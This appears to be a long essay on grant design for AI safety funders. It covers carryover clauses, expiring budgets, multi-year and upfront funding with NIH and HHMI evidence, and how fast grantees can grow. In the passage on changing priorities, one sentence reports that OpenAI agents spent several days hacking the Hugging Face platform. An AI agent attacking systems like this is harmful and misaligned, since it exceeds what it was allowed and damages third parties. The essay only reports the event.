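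If carryover doesn't persuade organizations to save, the funder should audit all spending above some threshold *a*. Suppose the budget can cover any need and needs are spread evenly from 0 to *u*. Raising the threshold by a dollar lets every organization with needs below it, a fraction *a*/*u* of them, misspend one more dollar. It also saves the funder an audit of the fraction 1/*u* whose needs lie right at the threshold. If an audit costs *c* and a returned dollar is worth λ to the funder, the two balance when

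λ*a*/*u* = *c*/*u*, so *a* = *c*/λ.

For example, if an audit costs $20,000 and a returned dollar does 50 cents of good, the funder should check only spending above $40,000.

Carryover changes which spending is suspicious. In Siemroth's illustration with full carryover, an organization that needs less than 40 spends 40 and saves 60. One that spends nearly its whole budget must need the money, because otherwise it would save more. Auditing the biggest spenders therefore wastes money, and the funder should instead audit spending around 40. If it audits spending between 20 and 60, organizations that need 20 or less will spend only 20.

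Whether letting organizations keep unspent money helps depends on whether an auditor can tell what an organization needed. An auditor can confirm that a research group bought $50,000 of computing, but only another researcher can judge whether the experiment was worth running, and that researcher may well disagree with the group. Audits of AI safety grants are therefore better at catching fraud and luxury spending than mediocre experiments.

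According to Siemroth's summary, Malenko (2019) studies whether organizations that like to overspend should have annual budgets. In Malenko's model, the best arrangement is a non-expiring account for small projects, which the funder tops up over time. The funder pays for large projects directly, after an audit confirms that they are worthwhile. General support with a separate application for large computing purchases would come close to this arrangement.

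### The case for letting money expire

Siemroth argues that carryover is low-risk because the worst outcome is that an organization wastes the money next year instead of this year. Khalil, Kim and Lawarree (2019) disagree, arguing in *Use It or Lose It* that an expiring budget can make people work harder.

In their basic model, an official has one budget and one project. By planning well and negotiating with suppliers, the official can raise the chance that the project is cheap. If it is expensive and the budget expires, the official does less of the project and wastes the remaining money. With carryover, the official can wait a year and try again with the same chance of success. That second chance is valuable, but it also makes failure matter less, so the official may put in less effort.

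If *p* is the chance of success that the official's effort produces under an expiring budget, the chance on each attempt under carryover is

2*p*/(1 + 2*p*).

When *p* is 60%, carryover lowers the chance on each attempt to 55%, but two attempts bring the overall chance to 79%, so carryover is clearly better. When *p* is 90%, carryover lowers the chance on each attempt to 64% and the overall chance is 87%, so the expiring budget is slightly better. The two are equally good when *p* is about 87%.

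Khalil and colleagues find that expiring budgets are more likely to be the better choice when the budget is large or the official is highly motivated. An official who cares about the mission hates wasting money and will work hard to avoid having any left when the budget expires. This suggests that even mission-driven AI safety organizations may need deadlines.

The 87% makes me doubt that the argument carries over to research, because few alignment experiments are that likely to succeed at the first attempt, however hard the team works. The argument fits a training course or a conference better, since good planning nearly guarantees that those will happen on budget. The gain from expiry can also be tiny. When Khalil and colleagues extend the model so that the official receives a new budget every year, their example has a 98.7% chance of low costs with expiring money and 98.6% with carryover.

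Hoarding is a more practical worry, because balances can grow for years without anyone deciding to let them. In 2008, Senator Tom Coburn criticized the Justice Department for keeping billions of unspent dollars instead of returning them to taxpayers. Fichtner acknowledges the concern that carryover accounts could become "rat holes" and proposes several limits. An office could carry over up to 5% of its contract budget into its own separate account and would have to spend the money within two years. If any of the balance remained after one year, the office could carry over only half of it. The office would also report midyear on how much it expected to have left and why.

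The most serious objection is that the funder may reduce the next grant by the amount saved. If a funder thinks an organization should have $1 million next year, and the organization has $200,000 left over, the funder will naturally grant $800,000. The organization then gains nothing by saving, and if it expects this, it will spend the $200,000 before the funder decides on the next grant. Liebman and Mahoney prove that in their model an agency never carries over any money if Congress is free to set each new budget this way. A funder can remove the benefit of carryover just by giving its money where it is most needed.

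Carryover helps even when an agency will probably lose its savings. Liebman and Mahoney calculate that if an agency has only a 25% chance of keeping them, carryover still brings more than half of the full gain. Even a one-in-four chance of paying for something useful next year is better than almost certainly buying something nearly worthless today.

### What a carryover clause needs to promise

Chicago Booth Review (2013) describes two commitments that Congress would have to make for carryover to work: not to take the saved money for other purposes, and not to cut later budgets because of it. An AI safety grant could make both in a couple of sentences:

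> The grantee may keep up to 20% of the grant for 12 months after the end date and spend it on the same purpose without asking permission. A balance within this limit will not reduce any later grant.

A 20% limit is generous by government standards. But in a six-person organization that spends three-quarters of its money on staff, one position vacant for a year leaves an eighth of the annual budget unspent. The British limit of 4% for small departments would cover less than a third of that. Twelve months is also longer than the simulated agency needed, but finding another researcher can take longer than finding another supplier, and the organization may have no new grant to fall back on.

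Grantees should be able to carry over unspent money automatically, whereas Coefficient Giving's and DSIT's grantees have to ask for permission. Asking tells the funder that the organization has money left, and a director who doesn't yet know the answer has a reason to spend it now. If the funder pays in arrears, it also has to set the carried-over money aside. Otherwise the carryover clause will be worthless, as British departments' balances were in 2010.

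The promise about renewal is the hardest to keep. It can't oblige the funder to renew, since the funder may have lost confidence in the work, and it shouldn't protect every balance, however large, because some organizations hold more than they can use well. The funder can also make smaller grants in later years. Siemroth finds that a declining budget can even encourage saving, as long as the funder sets the amounts in advance rather than in response to the balance.

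For organizations on general support, this second sentence matters more than the first, because they can already keep unspent money and only have to worry about renewal. A funder could make it believable by deciding the size of the next grant before looking at the bank balance. A program officer could set the size from the organization's plans, and a colleague could then check the balance and speak up only if it is over the limit. Liebman and Mahoney suggest something similar for Congress, which is to leave carried-over amounts out of the standard budget tables it sees.

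## What do multi-year commitments improve, and what do they cost?

Carryover gives an organization more time to spend money it already has. A multi-year commitment also tells it how much it will have in later years. The funder can pay the whole amount at the start or in tranches. An organization promised $3 million over three years can make the same plans either way, but with yearly tranches it has only $1 million in the bank at first and relies on the funder for the rest.

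The usual terminology doesn't clearly distinguish how long a grant lasts from when it is paid. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of US biomedical research, has long awarded grants that last several years and paid for them one year at a time. It recently began paying more of them in full at the start and called this "multiyear funding", although only the payment schedule was new.

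### Hiring and fundraising

Longer commitments most directly help with hiring. Suppose an organization depends on one-year grants and has an 80% chance of each renewal. Its chance of still having the money in the third year is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A researcher who would have to leave a secure job or move to another country may well turn down a job offer with those odds.

Funding interruptions do seem to make laboratories lose staff. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, cite two studies by Tham and colleagues in which interruptions to scientists' expected funding disrupted their spending and made it harder to keep skilled workers. On a larger scale, NIH spent its whole grant budget in both 2025 and 2026 but paid much of it late, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from AAMC, the association of US medical schools. After a government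 shutdown in autumn 2025, NIH's awards by the end of November were only about 5% of what they had been by that date in earlier years. Medical schools and universities cut staff and admitted fewer graduate students. AAMC represents institutions that want the money, and grant terminations caused some of these cuts, but a steady yearly total clearly wasn't enough to let laboratories plan.

Longer commitments also save time on fundraising. The professors in Myers and Tham's survey spent 9% of their working time raising money, and the figure was about 15% in an earlier survey. If a renewal takes three months, as it can with Coefficient Giving's animal welfare team, an organization has a renewal under way for a quarter of the time on one-year grants and a twelfth of the time on three-year grants. The funder saves time too, which matters when it is limited more by staff than by money.

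### Why tolerating failure can encourage exploration

Funders often say that longer grants let researchers take more risks. The economist Gustavo Manso developed a theory of when this should happen, and *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested it on biologists. In the theory, a researcher can use a familiar method or try a new one that will probably fail. Trying the new one is worthwhile partly because the researcher learns something useful for later work.

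For example, suppose a team has two years of work ahead. The familiar method succeeds half the time in each year, and a success is worth 1. The new method has a 30% chance of working. If it works, it produces 1.5 in each year. If it doesn't, the team learns this in the first year and goes back to the familiar method. The expected values are

familiar method in both years: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

new method first: 0.3 × 1.5 + (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25.

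The new method is slightly worse in the first year but much better over two years. If the funder renews only teams that succeed in the first year, though, trying the new method cuts the team's chance of renewal from 50% to 30%, so a team that wants to survive will stay with the method it already knows.

The funder therefore has to promise the second year and keep the promise even when it would rather not. Suppose another team could produce 0.6 in the second year. Once the new method has failed, the funder would get more that year by switching to the other team, because the familiar method is worth only 0.5. But if the first team expects the funder to switch, it will use the familiar method from the start, and the funder will get at most 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 instead of 1.25.

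Tolerance alone would also let a team do little work. Manso's scheme therefore rewards long-term success and gives researchers prompt feedback so that they don't waste years on ideas that aren't working.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research, comes close to this scheme. The appointments that Azoulay and colleagues studied began in the 1990s and usually lasted five years, though HHMI has since extended its appointments to seven, according to Myers and Tham. HHMI encouraged the scientists it appointed to drop projects that weren't working. At the first review, 15.5% of the scientists in the study lost their appointments, and their achievements made no significant difference to the outcome. At the second review, 28.3% lost their appointments, and by then achievements did matter. Scientists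 who lost their appointments received two more years of funding while they looked for other support. NIH's standard project grants, by contrast, typically lasted three to five years, paid for experiments that the scientist had described in advance, and were hard to renew after a failure.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who depended mainly on NIH funding. HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of its funding. To reduce this bias, the researchers dropped 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists. They then compared how much each group's output had changed.

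An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%. The increase was 55% for papers among the 5% most cited and 97% for those in the top 1%. HHMI scientists also changed topics more and published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues take these flops as a sign of risk-taking, but the change in topics is better evidence, because scientists who publish 39% more papers should have more flops anyway.

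The HHMI scientists' output didn't pull ahead until four or five years after their appointment. A funder that judged them after a two-year grant would have seen no benefit.

The study can't show how much of the benefit came from longer support, because HHMI also gave its scientists more money, freedom, feedback and prestige, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Per dollar, HHMI scientists published no more papers than those with NIH grants. That is a serious limitation for judging spending quality, although paper counts are a poor measure if a few outstanding papers matter most.

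NIH's rules didn't always prevent bold research, either. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to NIH with three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way of changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. It worked within four years, NIH renewed the grant, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Few scientists would have taken that risk, since by his own account NIH would have ended his funding if he hadn't had good results in time.

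### What professors say they would do with a longer grant

Long grants are hard to compare with short ones because they are usually larger too. Among the 222,041 grants to US universities that Myers and Tham examined, each extra year was associated with about $500,000 more in funding. To separate length from size, they surveyed professors at about 150 universities about hypothetical grants and analyzed 4,175 responses. Each professor considered a grant of $100,000 to $2 million, available for two to ten years, and chose from a list of five the two most important changes it would allow.

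Doubling the length of a grant reduced the share of professors who would use it to work faster by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. It had no clear effect on the share who would take more risks, except among tenured professors, for whom the effect was about seven points larger than for the others. Larger grants mainly encouraged professors to expand existing projects. Realistic changes in size or length, of 15% to 30%, would shift these choices by only one or two points. Myers and Tham conclude that grant terms probably matter more for who applies than for what the winners do.

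In another part of the survey, professors were willing to give up only about $50,000 of a grant, on average, for an extra year to spend the rest. The extra year brought no extra money, so this measures only the value of a later deadline. When an AI safety organization gets a three-year grant instead of a two-year one, it usually gets another year of salaries as well. The survey can therefore help a funder decide whether to spread $2 million over three years, but it is little help in deciding whether to promise $3 million instead of $2 million.

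The professors also have more job security than most AI safety researchers. Their universities employ them, and 59% had tenure, whereas a researcher at a small nonprofit may lose their job when the grant ends. The survey suggests that people with secure jobs take risks when they have long grants. Grant length might affect AI safety researchers more, because it largely determines how secure their jobs are. But only about 3% of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, and people may act differently with a real grant than they say they would with an imaginary one.

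### NIH pays more grants upfront

NIH's recent change shows that paying grants upfront can have drawbacks even when the commitments stay the same. According to AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding*, NIH adopted a policy in 2025 of reserving half of its funding for new and renewed project grants for grants paid in full at the start. It did so because commitments from earlier years use up much of each new budget.

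The number of new and renewed project grants fell from 10,265 in 2024 to 8,161 in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers*. The success rate, which is the share of applications that NIH funds, fell from 18.5% to 13.0%. The policy wasn't responsible for all of this. Applications rose by 13%, from 55,418 to 62,592. If they had stayed at the 2024 level, the success rate would have been

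8,161 / 55,418 = 14.7%.

So fewer awards account for 3.8 points of the fall, and more applications for the other 1.7.

NIH says upfront payment was "likely" part of the reason for the drop in awards, and a rough calculation suggests how large a part. According to AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026), upfront payments for new and renewed project grants rose from $960 million in 2024 to $2.2 billion in 2025, an increase of about $1.2 billion. NIH would have paid for the first year of those grants anyway. If the first year is a third of the cost, about $800 million of the increase went to later years. At the 2024 average of about $620,000 per project award, that money could have started about 1,300 more grants, or just under 1,000 if the first year is half the cost. The actual number of awards fell by 2,104.

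NIH also paid upfront partly because it had fallen behind on spending. By the summer of 2025, delays and terminations had left its spending about 20% below the previous year's level, and paying for several years at once was a quick way to use up the budget before it expired on September 30.

### Why new grants fall and then recover

Moving to upfront payment has a large but temporary cost. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and makes four-year grants of $1 million a year. If it pays annually, it supports 100 projects at a time, with 25 ending and 25 beginning each year.

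If the funder starts paying new grants in full, each one costs $4 million in its first year, and the funder must still pay the grants it has already promised.

| Year | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Projects running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $75M | $25M | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | $75M | $25M | 6.25 | 81.25 |
| 2 | $50M | $50M | 12.5 | 68.75 |
| 3 | $25M | $75M | 18.75 | 62.5 |
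| 4 | $0 | $100M | 25 | 62.5 |
| 5 | $0 | $100M | 25 | 81.25 |
| 6 | $0 | $100M | 25 | 93.75 |
| 7 | $0 | $100M | 25 | 100 |

The number of new grants takes three years to recover, and the number of running projects takes six. In total, the funder starts 37.5 fewer grants, worth $150 million. That money still pays for research, but grantees now hold it as advance payment for later work.

A funder can reduce the drop by switching gradually or by starting with short grants. If it paid only half of its money for new grants upfront, the first-year number would fall from 25 to about 16. With two-year grants, even a complete switch would halve the number of new grants for only one year.

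NIH grantmaking partly recovered in 2026. According to AAMC, the number of competitive grants of all types fell by 19% in 2025, then rose to 15,680 in 2026, 2% below its 2024 level. Among project grants, a narrower category, NIH paid about 10% of new and renewed grants upfront in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. Congress had limited upfront payments in 2026 to the previous year's amount, and more than half of the grants NIH paid this way were small exploratory ones lasting up to two years.

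The recovery makes sense, because a grant that NIH paid in full in 2025 needed no money in 2026. The total number of grants, including yearly continuations, still fell from about 58,500 to 56,600. Some of that decline reflects how grants are counted, since a prepaid project drops out of the count in its second year even though the research continues.

The biggest drop in the share of applications funded may still be ahead, because the president's 2027 budget proposes paying all new and renewed project grants upfront. In 2025, the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, had already estimated that it would fund 4% of applications for two common types of grant, down from 9%.

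Younger scientists didn't fare noticeably worse than others in 2025, though they might seem most at risk when there are fewer new grants because they have no earlier ones to support them. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the share of applicants who won one of NIH's main project grants fell from 26% to 19% among those within ten years of their degree, and from 27% to 20% among established scientists. In October 2026, NIH (2026) announced a record number of grants to early-career investigators.

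Upfront payment keeps the number of new grants steadier when a budget grows, an advantage that matters more in a growing field. Suppose the budget in the example doubles to $200 million and stays there. A funder that pays annually and spends everything would start 125 grants in the first year, only 25 in each of the next three, and 125 again in the fifth. A funder that pays upfront would start 50 every year, because it can't promise money it hasn't received.

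Multi-year commitments may have left NIH with too little money for new grants after its budget doubled between 1998 and 2003. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg, 2026) reports that within a couple of years of the doubling's end, the success rate for applications had fallen from over 30% to 20% or less. Berg, who ran one of NIH's institutes at the time, found that applications also grew especially fast after the doubling, so earlier commitments were probably only part of the cause. AI safety funders whose budgets are doubling now could create the same problem by committing next year's budget to grants they make this year.

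### Three large AI safety grants

Coefficient Giving has recently made several large multi-year commitments. The table shows its recommended grants to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems even if they are misaligned; Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress; and BlueDot Impact. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists the BlueDot grant.

| Organization | Commitment | Length | Average per year |
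|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | over $70M | 2 years | over $35M |
| Epoch AI | $68M | 3 years | $22.7M |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6M | 3 years | $8.5M |

The announcements don't give payment schedules, but Epoch's grant is probably paid in yearly installments. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of the donations it has received, shows $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Three payments of that size would total $68.2 million. If the grant is paid yearly, Epoch can plan to roughly triple its capacity, as it is doing, but it still depends on Coefficient to pay the remaining $45 million or so.

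A multi-year commitment can change after it is announced, so its later years aren't guaranteed. Open Philanthropy (2024), now Coefficient Giving, announced a two-year grant to BlueDot of about $4,977,548. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024) now lists the same grant at $2,468,511, just under half, and shows that the amount changed in February 2025, without a reason. BlueDot later got a grant ten times as large, so any loss of confidence was brief, and the second year's money may have become part of a new arrangement.

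Coefficient Giving could move to upfront payment more easily than NIH. NIH must fit its payments into each year's budget, whereas a foundation with large investments can pay more in the early years without making fewer new grants. The foundation gives up the return on that money, but the grantee can earn a return on it. Smaller funders that raise and spend their money each year are closer to NIH's position.

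### When priorities change within months

AI safety priorities can change faster than a three-year grant allows. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and some of the most useful work responds to events nobody planned for. For example, a grant proposal from two years earlier couldn't have included the independent investigation that Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct after OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

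An organization with a general support grant can respond to such events without asking anyone, as HHMI's scientists could. A long restricted grant is riskier because it can tie good researchers to a question that no longer matters. Funders can set length and restriction separately, and combining a long term with a narrow purpose gives up most of the benefit HHMI sought.

General support doesn't solve the funder's own problem, which is that it may later find a better organization to fund. Suppose that a promise of future money makes that money 10% more valuable, because the organization hires better people and spends less time fundraising. But if the funder would have preferred to move the money elsewhere by then, keeping the promise makes it only half as valuable as the alternative. With *p* as the chance that the funder would have preferred to move the money, a promised dollar is worth

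1.1 × (1 − *p*) + 0.5 × *p* = 1.1 − 0.6*p*,

compared with 1 for a dollar that the funder keeps free. The promise is worthwhile if *p* is below one in six.

If a funder has a 10% chance each year of wanting to stop, *p* is 10% for the second year of a grant and 19% for the third, so the funder should promise two years but not three. If the chance is only 5% a year, three years is fine. These percentages are invented to illustrate how the best length depends on how fast the field is changing. A funder might reasonably give an established research group three years and a new policy campaign one.

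Short timelines to transformative AI are also an argument for committing early. Coefficient Giving argues that organizations need time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more than money in two years. A two-year commitment now may do more good than a series of one-year grants, even if the funder expects its priorities to change.

### When the funder can't pay

A funder's commitments can lose their value suddenly, as happened with the FTX Future Fund. The fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by September it had committed about $160 million, including many grants for AI safety. On November 10 its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

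A three-year promise was no better than a one-year promise for grantees still waiting for their money. Grantees that already had the cash were better off, but they could still lose it. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate try to recover some payments from the previous two years, which can include gifts to charities. Some grantees therefore didn't know whether they could spend money already in their accounts.

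Most funders' troubles will be less dramatic, and upfront payment protects a grantee well if its funder merely becomes poorer or changes its mind. According to Manifund, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for one researcher in October 2026, he lost the unpaid remainder but had already received an earlier grant. An organization about to sign a three-year lease should therefore count the money it holds separately from the money it expects.

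A grantee should also consider what its funder's wealth depends on. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends partly on the company's value. Epoch AI invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that they would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge against rapid AI progress, but a grantee that did the same while relying on a funder with AI wealth could lose both its reserves and its next grant payment if AI stocks crashed.

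## When does an organization have more money than it can use well?

An organization with a multi-year commitment can work out how many people it can afford to hire, but it may not be able to hire that many well. Its absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money it can use in a given period before each further dollar would do more good if the funder spent it elsewhere. An organization with more than this has too much money, even if all of its spending does some good.

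Whether an organization has too much money also depends on what else its funder could support. Coefficient Giving says AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, so money it withholds from one organization may sit unspent until another finds staff. A small fund that turns away excellent applicants every month should stop adding to one organization's funding sooner.

### What limits growth

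In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can grow. New managers become useful once they know the firm and its people, and only the existing managers can teach them. The more newcomers a firm takes on at once, the less attention each one gets and the less time the existing managers have for current work. The limit rises as the newcomers learn the job and can train others.

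Suppose a small research group spends 80 hours reading applications and interviewing to fill one position, and the new researcher then needs five hours a week of a senior colleague's time for six months. Each hire takes about 210 hours in total. If the group hires ten people in a year and only two of its staff can judge and train them, those two, who are probably also its best researchers, each spend more than half their working year on hiring and training.

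Hiring standards are another limit. A group that hires 20 people instead of ten from the same pool of applicants has to take ten it ranked lower. Coordination also gets harder as the group grows, because six people form 15 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, 20 people form 190, and 50 people form 1,225. Teams and managers reduce the number of pairs who need to communicate, but someone has to set up the teams and find the managers.

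Companies tend to slow down after growing fast. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 100,000 Dutch firms in the 2010s and found that those that had added more staff through their own hiring grew less afterwards. An earlier study of 11,525 Swedish firms found the same. This fits Penrose's theory, but a firm may also slow down because it has reached the size it wanted, and slower growth later doesn't mean the earlier hires were a mistake.

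Merging with another organization brings in people who already work well together, but it may take years to ease the limit. In the Dutch data, buying another firm at first reduced a company's own growth, especially if the buyer was small and young. The benefit appeared two to four years later, when many AI safety grants would already have ended.

### Ten hires or twenty?

A simple model with invented numbers shows why people can disagree about whether an organization is growing too fast. Ten staff each produce one unit of good work a year, and the organization hires *h* more people at the start of the first year. Its output that year is

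10 + 0.5*h* − 0.025*h*².

Each newcomer does half a year's worth of useful work in the first year, while learning the job. The last term is the work everyone loses to training and coordination. This loss grows faster than the number of hires because newcomers compete for the same colleagues' time. From the second year, everyone is fully productive.

| New hires | First-year output | Second-year output | Two-year total |
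|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 20 | 32.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Hiring 20 people looks like a mistake after one year, because the organization has tripled its payroll and produced no more than if it had hired nobody. But by the end of the second year, it has produced more than it would have under any of the other hiring options.

But the number of hires that produces the most output may not be the best use of the money. Over two years, the first ten hires supply 20 staff-years and add 12.5 units of output, or 0.625 per staff-year. The next ten also supply 20 staff-years but add only 7.5 units, or 0.375 per staff-year. If the funder could get 0.5 units by paying for a staff-year elsewhere, it should fund only the first ten hires.

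The answer changes with the time horizon. Over *T* years, one more hire adds *T* − 0.5 − 0.05*h* units, while the same money would produce 0.5*T* elsewhere. The two are equal when

*h* = 10(*T* − 1).

So the organization should hire nobody if only the first year counts, 10 people if two years count, and 20 if three do. A funder who expects transformative AI within two years and one who expects it in ten could reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring plan, even if they agree about how good the organization is.

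All this assumes that the twentieth hire is as good as the first. A fairly small drop in hiring standards can cancel the benefit of a longer horizon. Over three years, the second ten hires add 17.5 units for 30 staff-years, or 0.58 per staff-year, which beats the funder's alternative. If, once trained, they are only 80% as productive as their colleagues, they add 13.5 units, or 0.45 per staff-year, which is worse than the alternative.

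The organization could also hire ten people in each of two years. If doubling the staff halves the loss from training a given number of newcomers, the organization produces 12.5 units in the first year and 23.75 in the second. Hiring all 20 at once produces 3.75 more units over the two years but takes ten more staff-years, so each extra staff-year again adds only 0.375 units.

### Why leaders may grow anyway

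The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that company managers often keep expanding when they should stop. He focused on free cash flow, the money a company has left after funding every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would be better off receiving this money, but managers gain power, and often higher pay, from running a bigger company.

The evidence on companies is mixed. *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (Core, Guay and Verdi, 2006) cites a study of eleven firms that invested too much and bought too many other companies after receiving large legal settlements. It also cites a much larger study in which firms with excess cash spent only modestly more on new projects and acquisitions.

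A charity might be more prone to this problem, since it has no shareholders to demand the money back. Its director may sincerely believe that a bigger organization will do more good. Growth also helps the charity win its next grant, because funders treat it as a sign of success.

Core and colleagues used the tax filings of 8,727 US charities from 1992 to 2001 to test what they do with spare money. They estimated how much cash and investments each charity would normally hold, given its size, field, state, access to loans and variation in income. They counted anything above that as excess.

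Charities whose excess holdings lasted for years mostly kept the money, and didn't expand their programs or buildings much faster than others. Of the charities that entered the top quarter for excess holdings, 62% were still there five years later. Charities in the top quarter spent 1.8 percentage points less of their budgets on programs, rather than administration and fundraising, and paid their chief executives about 8% more. This looks more like complacency than the empire-building Jensen described.

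These findings depend on the statistical model, though. Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of “Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms”*, reproduced the original results of higher pay and no extra program growth. But when they changed the model to fit the theory better, excess holdings were associated with faster program growth, a larger share of spending on programs and declining pay. Health and education organizations also made up over 60% of the original sample, and hospital endowments are a poor guide to how a 20-person research group will use three years of funding. High pay isn't a clear warning sign in AI safety, because Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to raise salaries to compete for talent.

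A subtler risk is that money makes an organization less inventive. *Swinging a double edged sword* (2010), a six-year study of companies, found that spare resources directly helped growth but weakened entrepreneurial management, roughly the habit of pursuing opportunities whether or not the resources are already there. That habit also helped growth, so by weakening it, spare resources indirectly held growth back.

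Kairos, which trains people for careers in AI safety, shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of being small. It had only three staff in January 2026, so it built programs that cost little per extra participant (Kairos, 2026). Its research mentorship program, SPAR, grew fivefold, and its program for university groups grew from 15 student organizers per semester to over 100. But Kairos thinks it was a mistake to put everything into a few large programs, because it had no spare capacity for short-lived opportunities. It was probably too small for some of the work it could have done. It now has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, and plans to hire more staff for SPAR and economize less on costs such as computing.

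### MacKenzie Scott's large gifts

The main evidence against the worry about too much money comes from grants by the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations in about five years. Recipients may spend the money on anything, at any time. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies donors, surveyed the recipients three times. The first survey went to over 700 organizations and received 277 replies (Fortune, 2022). The second went to 1,545 organizations (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds*, 2023). The third received 813 replies, a response rate of 43% (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, *Breaking the Mold*, 2025).

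Scott's median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget the year before. Even so, 81% of recipients' leaders reported no challenges in receiving or using the money, and only 2% reported a major one. Foundation leaders were much more worried. In a separate survey, 36% of them named recipients' inability to handle such large gifts as a drawback of Scott's approach, and 62% named the risk of a financial cliff, when a large grant runs out and leaves an organization with costs it can't cover. Among recipients, 7% expected a lot of difficulty covering the costs of work the gift had started, 21% some, and 54% little or none.

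The recipients mostly avoided trouble by spending slowly. Among organizations that received gifts in 2020, the median gift was $8 million and the median budget was $9 million. By the summer of 2024, the median organization had spent 60% of its gift, which suggests spending of about $1.2 million a year, or 13% of the budget. About two-thirds of all recipients hired staff with the money, but the median number added was two, in a group with a median staff of 50.

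Tax filings also suggest moderate growth. Recipients' expenses rose by nearly 50% in the two years after the gift, compared with about 25% at similar organizations. Recipients also had about twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

This is good evidence that an organization can receive a very large sum without harm if it can choose when to spend the money, but weak evidence about organizations that triple in a year, because hardly any of Scott's recipients seem to have tried that. If the 2020 recipients had been given two years to use the money, a typical one would have had to spend $4 million a year on top of its $9 million budget, and its leader might have given very different answers.

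The cliff may also still be ahead, since only 15% of organizations had spent the whole gift. The 2020 recipients had spent the most but were no more worried than later ones, which is mildly reassuring.

Self-reports probably make the results look better than they are. Few leaders want to say they mishandled the largest gift they have ever received, and some may hope for another. More than half of the organizations didn't reply, and Smith Arrillaga and colleagues couldn't check whether those with problems were less likely to reply. Scott's team had also picked organizations with stable finances and experienced leaders. The center received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study.

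The surveys can't show whether the last million dollars of each gift did more good than it would have done elsewhere. Nearly a third of the organizations collected no information on how the gift affected the people they serve, and only 2% ran a randomized trial.

### How fast AI safety organizations are growing

Several AI safety organizations are growing much faster than Scott's recipients did.

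| Organization | Growth | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 6 to 20 staff in six months, about 50 planned within a year | $71M raised since 2022 |
| Kairos | 3 to 12 staff since January 2026, 18 planned by year-end | $50M for two years |
| Epoch AI | Roughly tripling its capacity | $68M for three years |
| Resolution | New organization | $160M |

BlueDot's figures come from its chief executive, via Manifund, and the headcount is approximate because BlueDot's website listed 18 people a few days later. If nobody left, about 70% of its staff had been there for less than six months. BlueDot's *About us* confirms the plan to reach 50 staff, which is the size the careers organization 80,000 Hours reported for early 2026 in its *Half-year update* (2026). BlueDot's staff of 20 would have to hire 30 people, equivalent to 15 hires in the model above.

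BlueDot clearly knows about the problem that Penrose described. When it had eight staff, it advertised for someone to build the recruiting and training systems it would need to grow past 25 people. The advertisement, *Head of Operations*, set the goal of tripling the team "without losing quality or speed". Hiring that person before most of the others was sensible, though it doesn't guarantee that the systems will work.

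A small staff can also use a lot of money by passing it on. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each. Kairos will probably do something similar with part of its money. Even if all 18 of its planned staff earned $270,000, the highest salary it advertises, their base pay would be under $5 million a year, while its grant averages $25 million a year. The rest has to go to further hiring or to expenses such as events, computing, student groups and new projects. How much money these organizations can use well depends less on how many people they can hire than on how many good grants and programs those people can run.

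Epoch's growth seems to match its funding. Coefficient Giving says its new grant to Epoch is more than double its support over the previous four years, so its average annual support has risen at least 2.7 times. Epoch plans to use the grant to expand its data and benchmarking work and start new programs on the economics of AI.

Resolution has an advantage over most new organizations because many of its staff already know each other. It brings together researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Resolution still has to combine the two groups across Berkeley, London, Melbourne and elsewhere, and the Dutch evidence suggests this may slow it down at first.

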